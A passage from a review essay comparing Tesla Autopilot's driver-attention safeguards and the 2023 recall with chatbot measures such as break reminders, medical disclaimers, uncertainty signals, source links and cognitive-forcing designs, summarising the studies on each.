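The optional setting was the remedy for crashes in which drivers accidentally overrode the steering. It was off by default on cars that received the update after sale, so owners had to find it in a menu, and they could turn it off again, even while driving. Tesla later changed the sensitivity of the checks that follow activation. As a result, safeguards varied among cars with the recall software and could change over time.

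About 90% of the cars had the update by the end of March 2024 and almost 99% by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). These figures include cars whose owners never turned the optional setting on.

By late April 2024, NHTSA had identified 20 crashes in cars that already had the new software. These crashes fell into the same categories as the 467 on which NHTSA had based its original findings. The agency opened a recall query, RQ24-009, to determine whether the remedy was adequate. The query's opening summary, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), lists no injuries from the 20 crashes.

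| Type of crash | Before the recall (467) | With the recall software (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal | 45% | 45% |
| Loss of grip | 31% | 30% |
| Accidental steering override | 24% | 25% |

If the remedy had worked much better against one type of crash than the others, that type should have become a smaller share of the total. There is no visible shift, but 20 crashes are too few to rule one out. The accidental overrides are the most informative, because the remedy for them was simple and most owners would have had to look for it.

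We can't tell from these figures whether crashes became rarer overall. NHTSA's original 467 crashes average about seven a month, and the 20 later ones four or five. But the number of Teslas had grown, not every car had the update for the whole period, and the agency may not yet have received reports of recent crashes. The fall could reflect better safeguards, incomplete reports or both.

NHTSA's engineers also tested the remedy with the cabin camera covered and found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. This matters because some owners cover the camera. The test was preliminary, though, and does not show how the new software performs when the camera has a clear view.

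The staggered rollout allowed a better test of the remedy. For several months, cars with and without it were on the road at the same time, so their crashes per mile could have been compared under the same weather and traffic. NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly Autopilot mileage with and without the recall software, which this comparison requires. The last cars to get the update may have had older hardware, so the analysis would have to compare similar models.

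NHTSA has not yet published a closing summary for RQ24-009, the query it opened in April 2024, and the case appears to remain open. The agency's more recent work has concentrated on Full Self-Driving, which the query excludes. As a result, there is no public estimate of how the largest attempt yet to make drivers supervise Autopilot has affected crashes.

### Strikes and permission to text

The harshest part of the recall remedy is a one-week suspension of Autopilot. A driver can get a strike by letting an alert escalate or by receiving frequent warnings for inattention. Enough strikes lead to a "strikeout", which triggers the suspension. If drivers respond to consequences they dislike, losing the system for a week should deter them more than losing it for the rest of one journey.

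Nobody has published evidence on whether drivers behave better after a suspension. NHTSA asked Tesla for the date of every strike and suspension on each car, which would show whether drivers improved. Even then, a fair test would need to compare suspended drivers with drivers who had nearly as many strikes but weren't suspended, because people tend to do better after an unusually bad week anyway.

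Carmakers have a commercial reason to be lenient with drivers. A lockout takes away something the customer has paid for, and each alert annoys the driver in a way that a rival's car might not. At Tesla's annual meeting in November 2025, Elon Musk called texting at the wheel the "killer" application and complained that the car was "a little strict" about eyes on the road. He predicted that Tesla would allow texting within a month or two, after examining the safety statistics.

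On 4 December an X user asked Musk whether the latest version of Full Self-Driving allowed texting. He replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text* (Rogelberg, 2025) notes that texting while driving is illegal in almost every US state and that the Model Y manual forbids handheld devices while Autopilot is on. Musk's pay package depends partly on reaching 10 million active Full Self-Driving subscriptions.

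Musk's reply is good evidence about incentives but weaker evidence about the cars, since it does not establish how long a driver can use a phone before the camera system responds. But public permission to text can make a safeguard ineffective even if the software stays the same, because a driver who has heard from the chief executive that texting is sometimes fine will see an alert as unnecessary. Mueller told Rogelberg that condoning texting also invalidates existing safety assessments, which assume that the driver is supervising the car.

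Tesla's "Stay focused with FSD" message to drowsy drivers suggests the same thing. Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos* argues that a system built to keep drivers awake would pull the car over, and that Tesla built its monitoring to keep the feature on. Regulators can counter the incentive to keep it on by requiring the safeguard, but the recall shows that the result then depends heavily on whether the owner or the maker can switch the safeguard off.

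### Break reminders and periodic notices in chatbots

Chatbot makers face a similar conflict, because an effective reminder may lead the user to leave. OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025. During long sessions, users saw a pop-up suggesting a break, with a button to keep chatting. The pop-up is like Autopilot's first alert, but it doesn't escalate, and users can dismiss it with one tap.

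Two US states require periodic notices from companion chatbots, which simulate a friend, partner or confidant. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires a notice telling users of any age that they are not communicating with a human. It must appear at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours after that. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a notice every three hours for users the operator knows are minors, and that notice must also suggest a break.

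Makers of AI assistants do set firmer limits on use, but rarely to keep adults safe. ChatGPT's message limits, for example, ration computing power. The closest equivalent to a lockout came from Character.AI, which in autumn 2025 capped open-ended chats for under-18s at two hours a day and then ended them. The company aimed to protect young people from harmful relationships with chatbots rather than from wrong answers.

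OpenAI has not published figures on how many people take a break when ChatGPT suggests one, or what they do afterwards. Neither state's law came with a trial of its notices. The nearest measurement comes from social media. TikTok gave teenagers a default limit of 60 minutes a day, after which they had to enter a passcode to continue, a step that takes more effort than ChatGPT's prompt. In the company's own test, average daily use fell by 1.4%, from about 108.5 minutes to 107, according to documents from a Kentucky lawsuit that NPR reported in October 2024.

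### Habituation and possible harm

People stop noticing a message that keeps appearing and never matters, a process called habituation. In a three-week field experiment that Anthony Vance and colleagues published in 2018, phone users became less and less likely to heed security warnings about the permissions of apps they installed. The decline was smaller when the warnings kept changing in appearance. A notice that repeats the same sentence every three hours is repetitive and unchanging, like the warnings that people heeded less over time.

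The Tesla drivers did not tune out in this way. When an alert came while their hands were off the wheel, they took an average of 2.8 seconds to put one back in both the first week and the fourth, despite hundreds of alerts in between. They probably kept responding because they would have lost Autopilot if they ignored an alert. ChatGPT users lose nothing by ignoring its reminder, so the drivers' steady responses are weak evidence of how chatbot users will behave.

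Reminders can also do harm. In Trends in Cognitive Sciences in 2026, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo objected to compulsory notices that a chatbot is not human. They argued that users of companion chatbots generally know this already, and that some confide in a chatbot because a machine will not judge them or gossip. Reminding a lonely or distressed person that their only confidant is not real could deepen the distress. The argument draws on research into how people relate to chatbots, and no trial has yet tested whether the notices have that effect. It suggests that timing matters, since a notice shown every three hours could arrive in the middle of a crisis.

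Tesla's alerts had a similar, smaller but measured drawback, because they drew drivers' eyes away from the road. A reminder could likewise interrupt someone who is checking a chatbot's answer against a medical site, which is the behavior it should encourage.

### Long sessions and wrong advice

Break reminders and periodic notices address two reasonable worries, long use and emotional attachment. In a four-week trial of 981 people, published in 2025 by researchers from MIT and OpenAI, those who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. Participants chose how much to use it, so heavy use may have been a result of loneliness as well as a cause.

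Over-reliance on advice is mostly a different problem, because one wrong answer can cause harm in the first minute. Participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues talked to their adviser for at most 25 minutes, and the physicians who received flawed diagnoses had 75 minutes, so a three-hour notice would not have appeared in either study. Someone who asks a chatbot ten questions a day in two-minute visits would never see the reminder either, but after two months they would have received 600 answers, 30 of them wrong if the error rate is 5%.

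The content of the notices does not help much either. A person who asks ChatGPT about a drug dose already knows that it is a machine, and may trust it for that reason. Reminding them does not help them judge whether the dose is right. Many such questions also fall outside the two state laws, which exempt tools used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity.

Long conversations do create one risk for advice, because ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows, as OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025. A reminder to start a new chat would make more sense than a reminder to pause, because a pause would not fix this if the user returned to the same conversation, with its earlier messages still there. Breaks may help people who approve an AI agent's actions for hours, if their declining attention is a true vigilance decrement.

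A lockout for chatbot advice would be harder to justify than one for Autopilot. A driver who loses Autopilot can still drive home, but someone who loses a chatbot while trying to understand a symptom may have no good substitute, and may guess or turn to another chatbot. The lockout would also block mostly right answers if the chatbot is usually reliable. If it is right 95 times in 100, suspending a careless user for 100 questions would withhold 95 right answers to prevent at most five wrong ones.

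## Names, warnings, training and stated uncertainty

Some drivers stop watching the road because they believe the car can manage without them, and an alert does little to change that belief. Carmakers and regulators have tried to correct it through product names and training. Chatbot makers use disclaimers, expressions of doubt and links to sources, and researchers have tested short lessons on how AI works.

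### What drivers infer from a name

Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, tested whether the name of a Level 2 system affects what people think they can safely do with it. In 2018, interviewers telephoned 2,005 US drivers and asked each about two of five systems, chosen at random and identified by name but not by manufacturer. InsideEVs' *IIHS: Consumers Can Overestimate Driver-Assist Like Tesla's Autopilot* reports that 48% thought it safe to take their hands off the wheel with "Autopilot", compared with 33% for "ProPilot Assist" and 27% for "Super Cruise". For napping, the figures were 6% with Autopilot and 3% with the other systems.

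About 800 people judged each name, so a gap of 21 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance. The beliefs were also backwards, because General Motors had designed Super Cruise for hands-free driving, while Tesla told Autopilot drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

Some respondents had presumably heard of Tesla's Autopilot, so its reputation may explain part of the gap. IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* concludes that the name suggests to drivers that they can look away and think about other things. The survey supports this as a claim about what people believe, but it did not measure how anyone drives. When NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation, it raised a similar concern and contrasted the name with the more cautious words other carmakers use, such as "assist" and "team".

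California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, accused Tesla of unlawfully misleading customers with the name "Autopilot", and an administrative law judge agreed after a five-day hearing in 2025. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) quotes the ruling, which placed the name in a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* explains that the department accepted the findings but permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension. It gave Tesla 60 days to act on the term "autopilot" before the dealer suspension would begin. Tesla stopped using the term and avoided the suspension.

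The threat of a penalty therefore changed the marketing. But the judge only had to decide whether the name misled customers, so the case produced no evidence that a different name makes drivers watch the road. Tesla still sells "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States, and the first part of that name implies more automation than "Autopilot" did.

### Training drivers

Training can explain a system's limits in more detail than a name can, but drivers may forget what they learn. The psychologists Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems tested this in a 2013 study of adaptive cruise control. They gave each of 51 people a correct, incomplete or incorrect description of the system, then had them drive with it in a simulator three times over six weeks. With practice, their understanding became more accurate, but they tended to forget limitations that they had read about and never encountered.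 This is a serious problem for training, because drivers most need to remember the failures they seldom see.

In an IIHS experiment published in 2020, 80 volunteers watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a Mercedes with a Level 2 system. Half first had a short lesson on the display's symbols. The lesson helped people notice when the automatic steering was inactive, though many still could not explain why. Both groups had trouble recognising that the car had not detected a vehicle ahead.

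Drivers who know a system's limits may still not act on them. Trent Victor and colleagues reported in 2018 that 21 of 76 drivers on Volvo's test track hit the object after half an hour of almost faultless automated driving, even though they had received explicit instructions about the system's limitations and their duty to supervise it. In the study by Mueller and colleagues, Tesla drivers took their hands off the wheel more and more despite training.

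The content of the training may matter. In the Volvo field trials, drivers whose training emphasised the system's benefits became distracted sooner than the others, though the groups also differed in other ways. If people forget limitations they never encounter, a better course would let them experience a failure on a test track or in a simulator, and repeat the lesson later. The evidence so far suggests that training improves drivers' knowledge for a while, but gives little reason to expect that it keeps them watching the road.

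### The decline of medical disclaimers

Chatbot makers can put a warning next to the advice itself, but explicit medical disclaimers have become rare. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 common patient questions, asking each question three times. They counted a disclaimer only if the answer stated that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for models released in 2022 to 0.97% for those released in 2025.

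The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which included disclaimers in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions. The rate for questions about medicines could therefore hardly fall any further. The researchers also sent their questions directly to the models rather than through the consumer apps, so they would not have seen the on-screen notices, such as "AI can make mistakes", that products like ChatGPT and Gemini display.

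Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) did in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, and found that 97% of 908 answers from four 2024 and 2025 models told the user to consult a professional. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examined 35,055 answers from 41 models to questions about mental health, and found that 85% referred the user to a professional while 11% said the model was not qualified. The decline is therefore real, but it is limited to statements about the model's lack of qualifications. Most answers still direct the user to a person with medical training, which is arguably more useful than a reminder that the chatbot is not medically trained.

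### Whether people act on a general warning

In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), 186 medical students diagnosed three fictional patients, then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for a different diagnosis. Half also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. The students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

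The title overstates the evidence. The students rarely took the advice even without a warning, so there was little reliance to reduce. The results are also compatible with the warning halving the odds of a student changing diagnosis or more than doubling them. Because the researchers wrote the cases so that either diagnosis was plausible, a student who switched had not necessarily accepted a wrong answer.

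*To Rely or Not to Rely?* provides the best evidence that a fixed warning can help. In it, 400 people answered two logical reasoning questions from a US law school admission test, saw advice from GPT-4o that was right or wrong at random, and answered again. For one group, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it and adapt it to the problem. Among people whose first answer differed from the advice, those without a reminder followed wrong advice 56% of the time and rejected right advice 34% of the time. With the reminder, the figures were 44% and 29%. The drop in rejecting right advice could be due to chance, but the ratio of justified to unjustified reliance improved significantly.

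The same people also estimated how many beans were in a photographed jar, but the reminder did not significantly improve that ratio on this task. This may be because a reader can recheck a logical argument but cannot count beans hidden in the middle of a jar. The reminder did not significantly improve final scores on either task. The researchers expect that people might start ignoring the reminder, but the experiment took about ten minutes, which was too short to show whether they would.

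A more detailed warning can lower trust without making people better at deciding when to trust. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) divided 500 US adults into five groups. One group saw only the standard warning below example conversations about health. The other four first worked through cards that described specific risks, with examples of bad answers. Trust in chatbots for health information averaged 3.13 out of 5 with the standard warning and 2.73 with the cards. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks. Explaining why models make errors had no clear additional effect.

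But people who saw the cards were no more confident that they could decide when to use a chatbot (3.85 out of 5, compared with 3.97). The cards made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions, but not for emotional companionship, which is some evidence that they were distinguishing between uses. Participants did not have to accept or reject any answers, so the study cannot show whether the fall in trust would have reduced over-reliance, increased under-reliance or both.

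### Blanket warnings and signals that track errors

A general warning that a chatbot makes mistakes applies equally to its right and wrong answers, so it gives the user no reason to check one answer more than another. At most, it corrects their idea of how often the chatbot is wrong.

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 40 are wrong. As in the earlier examples, an error costs $200, and a check costs $5 and catches 60% of errors. With a blanket warning, every answer has a 4% chance of being wrong, so a check saves $4.80 on average, slightly less than it costs. Now suppose a flag appears on 100 of the answers, including 30 of the 40 wrong ones. A flagged answer has a 30% chance of being wrong, so checking it saves $36 on average. An unflagged answer has about a 1.1% chance, so checking it saves only $1.33.

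| Signal and response | Answers checked | Errors that get through | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket warning, user checks nothing | 0 | 40 | $8,000 |
| Blanket warning, user checks everything | 1,000 | 16 | $8,200 |
| Flag that tracks errors, user checks flagged answers | 100 | 22 | $4,900 |
| Flag on 100 random answers, user checks those | 100 | About 38 | $8,020 |

Checking only the items marked by the useful flag prevents fewer errors than checking everything, but it takes a tenth of the work. If the flag is random, the same amount of work prevents almost no errors.

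A stated confidence level can be accurate on average and still have the same weakness as the blanket warning. If the chatbot in the example said it was 96% sure of every answer, it would be right as often as it claimed, but the number would not help anyone find the 40 errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes calibration, which is being right as often as stated, from discrimination, which is separating right answers from wrong ones. It points out that the two are only weakly related for many confidence scores.

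Existing disclaimers do not seem to be a good guide to which answers are unreliable. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* found almost no correlation, across ten fictional eye emergencies, between how often DeepSeek R1 gave a disclaimer and how often its answers were potentially harmful, though ten cases are too few to settle the matter. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, disclaimers appeared in 82.8% of answers to written questions about low back pain but only 28% of answers to questions with images. A user who took a missing disclaimer as a sign of reliability would have trusted the image answers more for no good reason.

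In the study by Reis and colleagues, the models gave urgent advice to seek help more often when the patient's symptoms were more serious. But three of the four also told most patients with minor complaints to see a professional, including people who could reasonably have cared for themselves at first. Patients who get the same advice for a rash as for a suspicious lump may learn to ignore it in both cases.

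### Stating uncertainty in words, colours and numbers

A chatbot can express doubt about a particular answer in ordinary language. In the 2024 study *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers included first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with them less often and gave more correct answers themselves. The improvement seemed to come from people accepting fewer of the engine's wrong answers, although they still accepted some. Impersonal doubt ("It's not clear, but...") had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

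Stated uncertainty helps most when it reflects the model's internal confidence, meaning the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. These probabilities give some indication of which answers are wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, compared a model's internal confidence with people's estimates of whether its answers were right. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became better calibrated, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants judged the answers but did not act on them, so the study measured trust, not reliance.

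Colour has worked less well. A third group in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* saw advice with red and pink marking the words where the model's confidence was lower. On the reasoning questions, they followed wrong advice 38% of the time, compared with 56% for those who saw plain advice. But they also rejected right advice more often, 48% compared with 34%. The second difference could be due to chance, but it is large enough to cast doubt on the benefit. The group also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful.

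Part of the problem is that the colours marked uncertainty about individual words. A model may give "large" and "big" similar probabilities while giving the fact itself a high probability, or it may give a high probability to every word of a false claim. Numbers can be just as hard to interpret. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested several ways of displaying uncertainty on medical questions, and some participants complained that they did not understand where the certainty values came from.

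A model's recommendations can be rated by other models instead of by the model itself. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial in which 72 physicians diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained planted errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average judgement of three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

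Of these trials, this one comes closest to the useful flag in the example, but the physicians who saw the traffic light also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, so the two effects are hard to separate. The overall score does not show whether these physicians wrongly rejected some good recommendations. In ordinary use, the light would also turn green for any mistake that all the models shared.

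### Sources beside the answer

A link to a source lets the user check an answer without knowing the subject. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested how much such links help. The researchers gave 308 people hard factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw an answer, with or without an explanation and three links, from a fictional AI called Theta that was right half the time.

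| What Theta provided | Accepted wrong answers | Rejected right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 78.2% | 32.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 82.8% | 21.8% |
| Answer and sources | 68.2% | 26.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 76.9% | 20.1% |

Sources reduced both kinds of mistake when there was no explanation. Explanations made people more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. The figures for wrong answers overstate Theta's influence, because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong unaided.

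The best design depends on how accurate the chatbot is. If these rates stayed the same, sources alone would lead to more correct final answers than sources with an explanation only if the chatbot was wrong more than about 43% of the time, and few people would use a chatbot that inaccurate. With a more accurate one, adding the explanation leads to more correct answers overall, although people also accept more of the chatbot's errors. A designer might still leave the explanation out where accepting an error does far more harm than missing a right answer.

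Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but opened none. Careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Even people who clicked usually accepted the wrong answer. Sources also made participants more confident in their final answers, including when Theta was wrong.

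The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, so they often contradicted Theta's errors. A source that appears to support an error can instead make people more likely to accept it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) asked physicians to rate whether the sources cited by a language model supported its answer. When they judged that at least one did, they adopted 77% of the correct advice that could have improved their answer, compared with 34% when they judged that none did. But they also gave up a correct answer for a wrong one 65% of the time, compared with 8% when they judged that no source supported the model's answer. The comparison relies on the physicians' own ratings, not random assignment, so some may have rated a source as supportive because the answer had already persuaded them.

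Contradictions within an answer can also alert readers. Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One contained the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures work out at about half. People accepted 69.7% of the self-contradictory answers and 83.3% of the consistent wrong ones. Because there were only three such questions, something else about them may have caused the difference. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions, which would warn the user about a specific answer.

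### Teaching people how chatbots work

A user who understands chatbots might supply the missing signal by recognising which questions chatbots tend to get wrong. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people who knew more about chatbots were better at reaching the right answer when the AI misled them. This does not show that teaching people about chatbots would produce the same skill, because those who already know more may also be more careful or better educated.

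Randomised tests are less encouraging. In 2025 Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru gave some final-year high school students a text explaining how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it properly. All the students then solved mathematical puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Overall, they adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations. Reading the text did not significantly reduce this rate, but it did lead students to ignore more of the correct recommendations.

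*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a more active lesson, in which people play the part of a language model in training. The 141 people who took it averaged 55.22 on a scale of self-reported AI literacy, compared with 51.44 for 133 people in a control group. But people can feel more knowledgeable without checking more answers or getting better at choosing which ones to check.

Longer courses do not remove the problem either. All the physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had completed 20 hours of training, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so it is unclear whether they would have done worse without the course. The traffic-light trial also recruited AI-trained physicians, and the extra signal improved their scores. This suggests that people who already know chatbots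 make mistakes can still benefit from being told which answers to doubt.

### The case for warning people anyway

General warnings are most useful to people who do not know that chatbots make mistakes. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people who knew less about language models trusted them more when they saw only the standard line, and the risk cards narrowed that gap. Averages can hide this benefit if most participants already know the information in the warning, as the medical students probably did.

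A warning can also suggest what to do. In *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021) asked 32 people to question simulated voice assistants about medicines. All the assistants gave potentially harmful advice, but half of the answers ended with a statement that the information was not an alternative to medical advice from a doctor. Participants said they would contact a health professional after 19 of the 64 answers with this statement and 4 of the 64 without it. The study was small and measured intentions in an imagined situation, but the difference was large, and the statement directed people to a better source of advice as well as warning them of a risk.

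Another argument for warnings is that people who will bear the consequences of an error have a right to know that the system makes errors, even if a trial shows that the warning changes nobody's choices. Similarly, a surgeon has to disclose a serious risk even if nearly every patient goes ahead with the operation. This argument also favours a more informative warning than "AI can make mistakes", such as one that includes the chatbot's error rate on the kind of question being asked.

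Warning people about a risk does not make a product safe, but makers have an interest in treating it as if it did. One of Bickmore's participants took the disclaimer to mean "Cover Yourself". A chatbot maker that can predict that most users will ignore a warning is in much the same position as Tesla was when it told drivers to stay attentive.

The remaining disagreement is about how often to warn. Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer on every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the question. Bickmore and colleagues recommend warning sparingly, when someone is seeking medical advice to act on, because several participants expected to stop taking a constant warning seriously. A permanent line on the screen could satisfy the right to be told, and answers could then include warnings only when an error is likely or would do serious harm.

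## Shared control, forced thinking and limits on use

Warnings and lessons work only if people act on them. Designers have two other options that depend less on persuasion. They can leave part of the work to the user, who then has to stay involved, or they can prevent people from using the system on roads or for topics where it is likely to fail.

### Cars that let the driver steer

A driver using lane centring may still want to move over a little, for example to give a lorry more room. In some Level 2 cars, lane centring keeps helping when the driver steers gently, which engineers call cooperative steering, but in others the same movement cancels it. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) compares four systems.

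| System | Hands on the wheel | When the driver steers within the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Ford BlueCruise | Not required on some roads | Lane centring stays on |
| Nissan/Infiniti ProPILOT Assist (version studied) | Required | Lane centring stays on |
| General Motors Super Cruise | Not required on some roads | Lane centring stops, then resumes once the driver has returned to the centre and stopped steering |
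| Tesla Autopilot | Required | Lane centring stops until the driver switches it on again |

A driver can share the steering more easily when the system yields to less force. The NTSB cites research by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) on reducing the force required. The car then holds the middle of the lane less precisely, and drivers can feel this, so they are less inclined to leave everything to the automation. The benefit is limited to systems that require hands on the wheel.

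The IIHS study was an online survey of 1,260 people who regularly used one of the four systems. They watched videos filmed from the driver's viewpoint, with the automation on. One showed a clear road. In another, the car passed a pickup whose trailer was touching the lane line, and in a third, the pickup and trailer had been weaving in and out of their lane. After each video, respondents said whether they would put their hands on the wheel and whether they would steer to one side.

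Owners of Ford and Nissan systems were 40% less likely than owners of General Motors and Tesla systems to say they would keep their hands off the wheel while passing the steady trailer, and 48% less likely with the weaving one. On the clear road, the two groups answered this question similarly. The Ford and Nissan owners were also 36% more likely to say they would steer to one side on the clear road, 26% more likely with the steady trailer and 29% more likely with the weaving one.

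These are relative differences. If half of the General Motors and Tesla owners would have kept their hands off, "40% less likely" would mean that 30% of the other owners would have done so, but if only a tenth would have, it would mean 6%. The differences are also in what owners said they would do, not in how they were observed to drive. Having just watched a trailer weave across a line, owners may have given the answer they thought a careful driver should give. That should affect both groups, so it does not explain the gap, but differences between the owners might. In another IIHS survey, cited by the NTSB, the share of owners comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% depending on the maker.

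Most respondents believed that their system stayed on when they steered, whether or not it did, so the gap is unlikely to come from drivers deliberately avoiding the trouble of switching it back on. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that the system's design may affect drivers' willingness to act regardless of how they think the system works.

Cooperative steering lets drivers take part in steering but doesn't make them. Both cars in the fatal BlueCruise crashes had it, but the San Antonio driver was not touching the wheel, and the Philadelphia driver appeared to be resting her forearms on it.

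### Forcing people to think first

The chatbot counterpart is cognitive forcing, meaning interface designs that make a person think before receiving or accepting a machine's answer. The person may have to answer first, wait for the advice, or respond to questions instead of reading a conclusion. Doctors used similar methods before AI, such as checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an influential early test with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and was wrong on a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others used forcing designs, in which they had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

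| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Forcing also made no significant difference to overall accuracy. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion at once and about 67% of the time with forcing. This small loss on three-quarters of the questions nearly cancelled the larger gain on the rest.

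If those rates held elsewhere, forced thinking would lower overall accuracy whenever the AI was wrong less than about a fifth of the time. Most people use chatbots that are wrong less often than that. This is a rough estimate from one experiment, but it suggests that chatbot makers should save forced thinking for questions where errors are likely or would do serious harm.

### Answering before the chatbot does

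The simplest way to force people to think is to ask for their answer before they see the AI's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, a 2026 study by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, tested this on 70 US physicians diagnosing written cases. The physicians used a customised GPT-4 that analysed each case, compared its analysis with theirs and set out where the two disagreed. One group answered before seeing the model's analysis, and the other saw the analysis first.

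Physicians who answered first scored 82% and those who saw the AI first scored 85%, compared with 75% for physicians using only conventional resources. The three-point gap could be due to chance, and the trial was large enough to detect only a gap of about ten points. The group that saw the AI first did significantly better, by 8.9%, on the final diagnosis and next steps. Answering first took 57 seconds longer per case, which could also be due to chance. The difference was 92 seconds after the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions. The physicians did not seem to mind the extra step, as about 95% of each group said they would use the tool in their daily work.

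The model alone scored 87%, and the researchers planted no errors, so the trial provides little evidence about protection from wrong advice. It did expose a risk that the model will copy the physician's answer, which would make its second opinion of little use as a check. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's own list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, but 3% of the time when it had not. The model could avoid copying by writing its analysis before it receives the user's answer.

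Whether people should start alone also depends on how much time they have. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to write a reasoned decision on a civic problem, using documents that varied in relevance and trustworthiness. Each participant could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o for the first third of the time, throughout, for the final third or not at all. The table shows average essay scores, which mainly reflect the number of valid arguments.

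| Time allowed | Chatbot at the start | Chatbot throughout | Chatbot at the end | No chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |

When people had 10 minutes, those who had to wait for the chatbot did worst. When they had 30 minutes, those who began alone had the highest scores, but none of the differences between the 30-minute groups was statistically significant. There is stronger evidence that the effect of when people get the chatbot depends on how much time they have. People who got the chatbot at the end of 30 minutes made about as many arguments as those who never had it, and their essays were less one-sided. Starting alone may therefore suit decisions people have time to think about, such as planning a pension, but not urgent ones, such as what to do about chest pain.

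Even people who answer before seeing the AI's advice can over-rely on it. Everyone in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* answered first, and many still followed wrong advice.

### Reasoning and questions instead of conclusions

One group in that experiment saw the model's reasoning without its conclusion. On the logic questions, they followed wrong advice 37% of the time, compared with 56% for people who saw plain advice. They also rejected correct advice more often (42% compared with 34%), though this difference could be due to chance.

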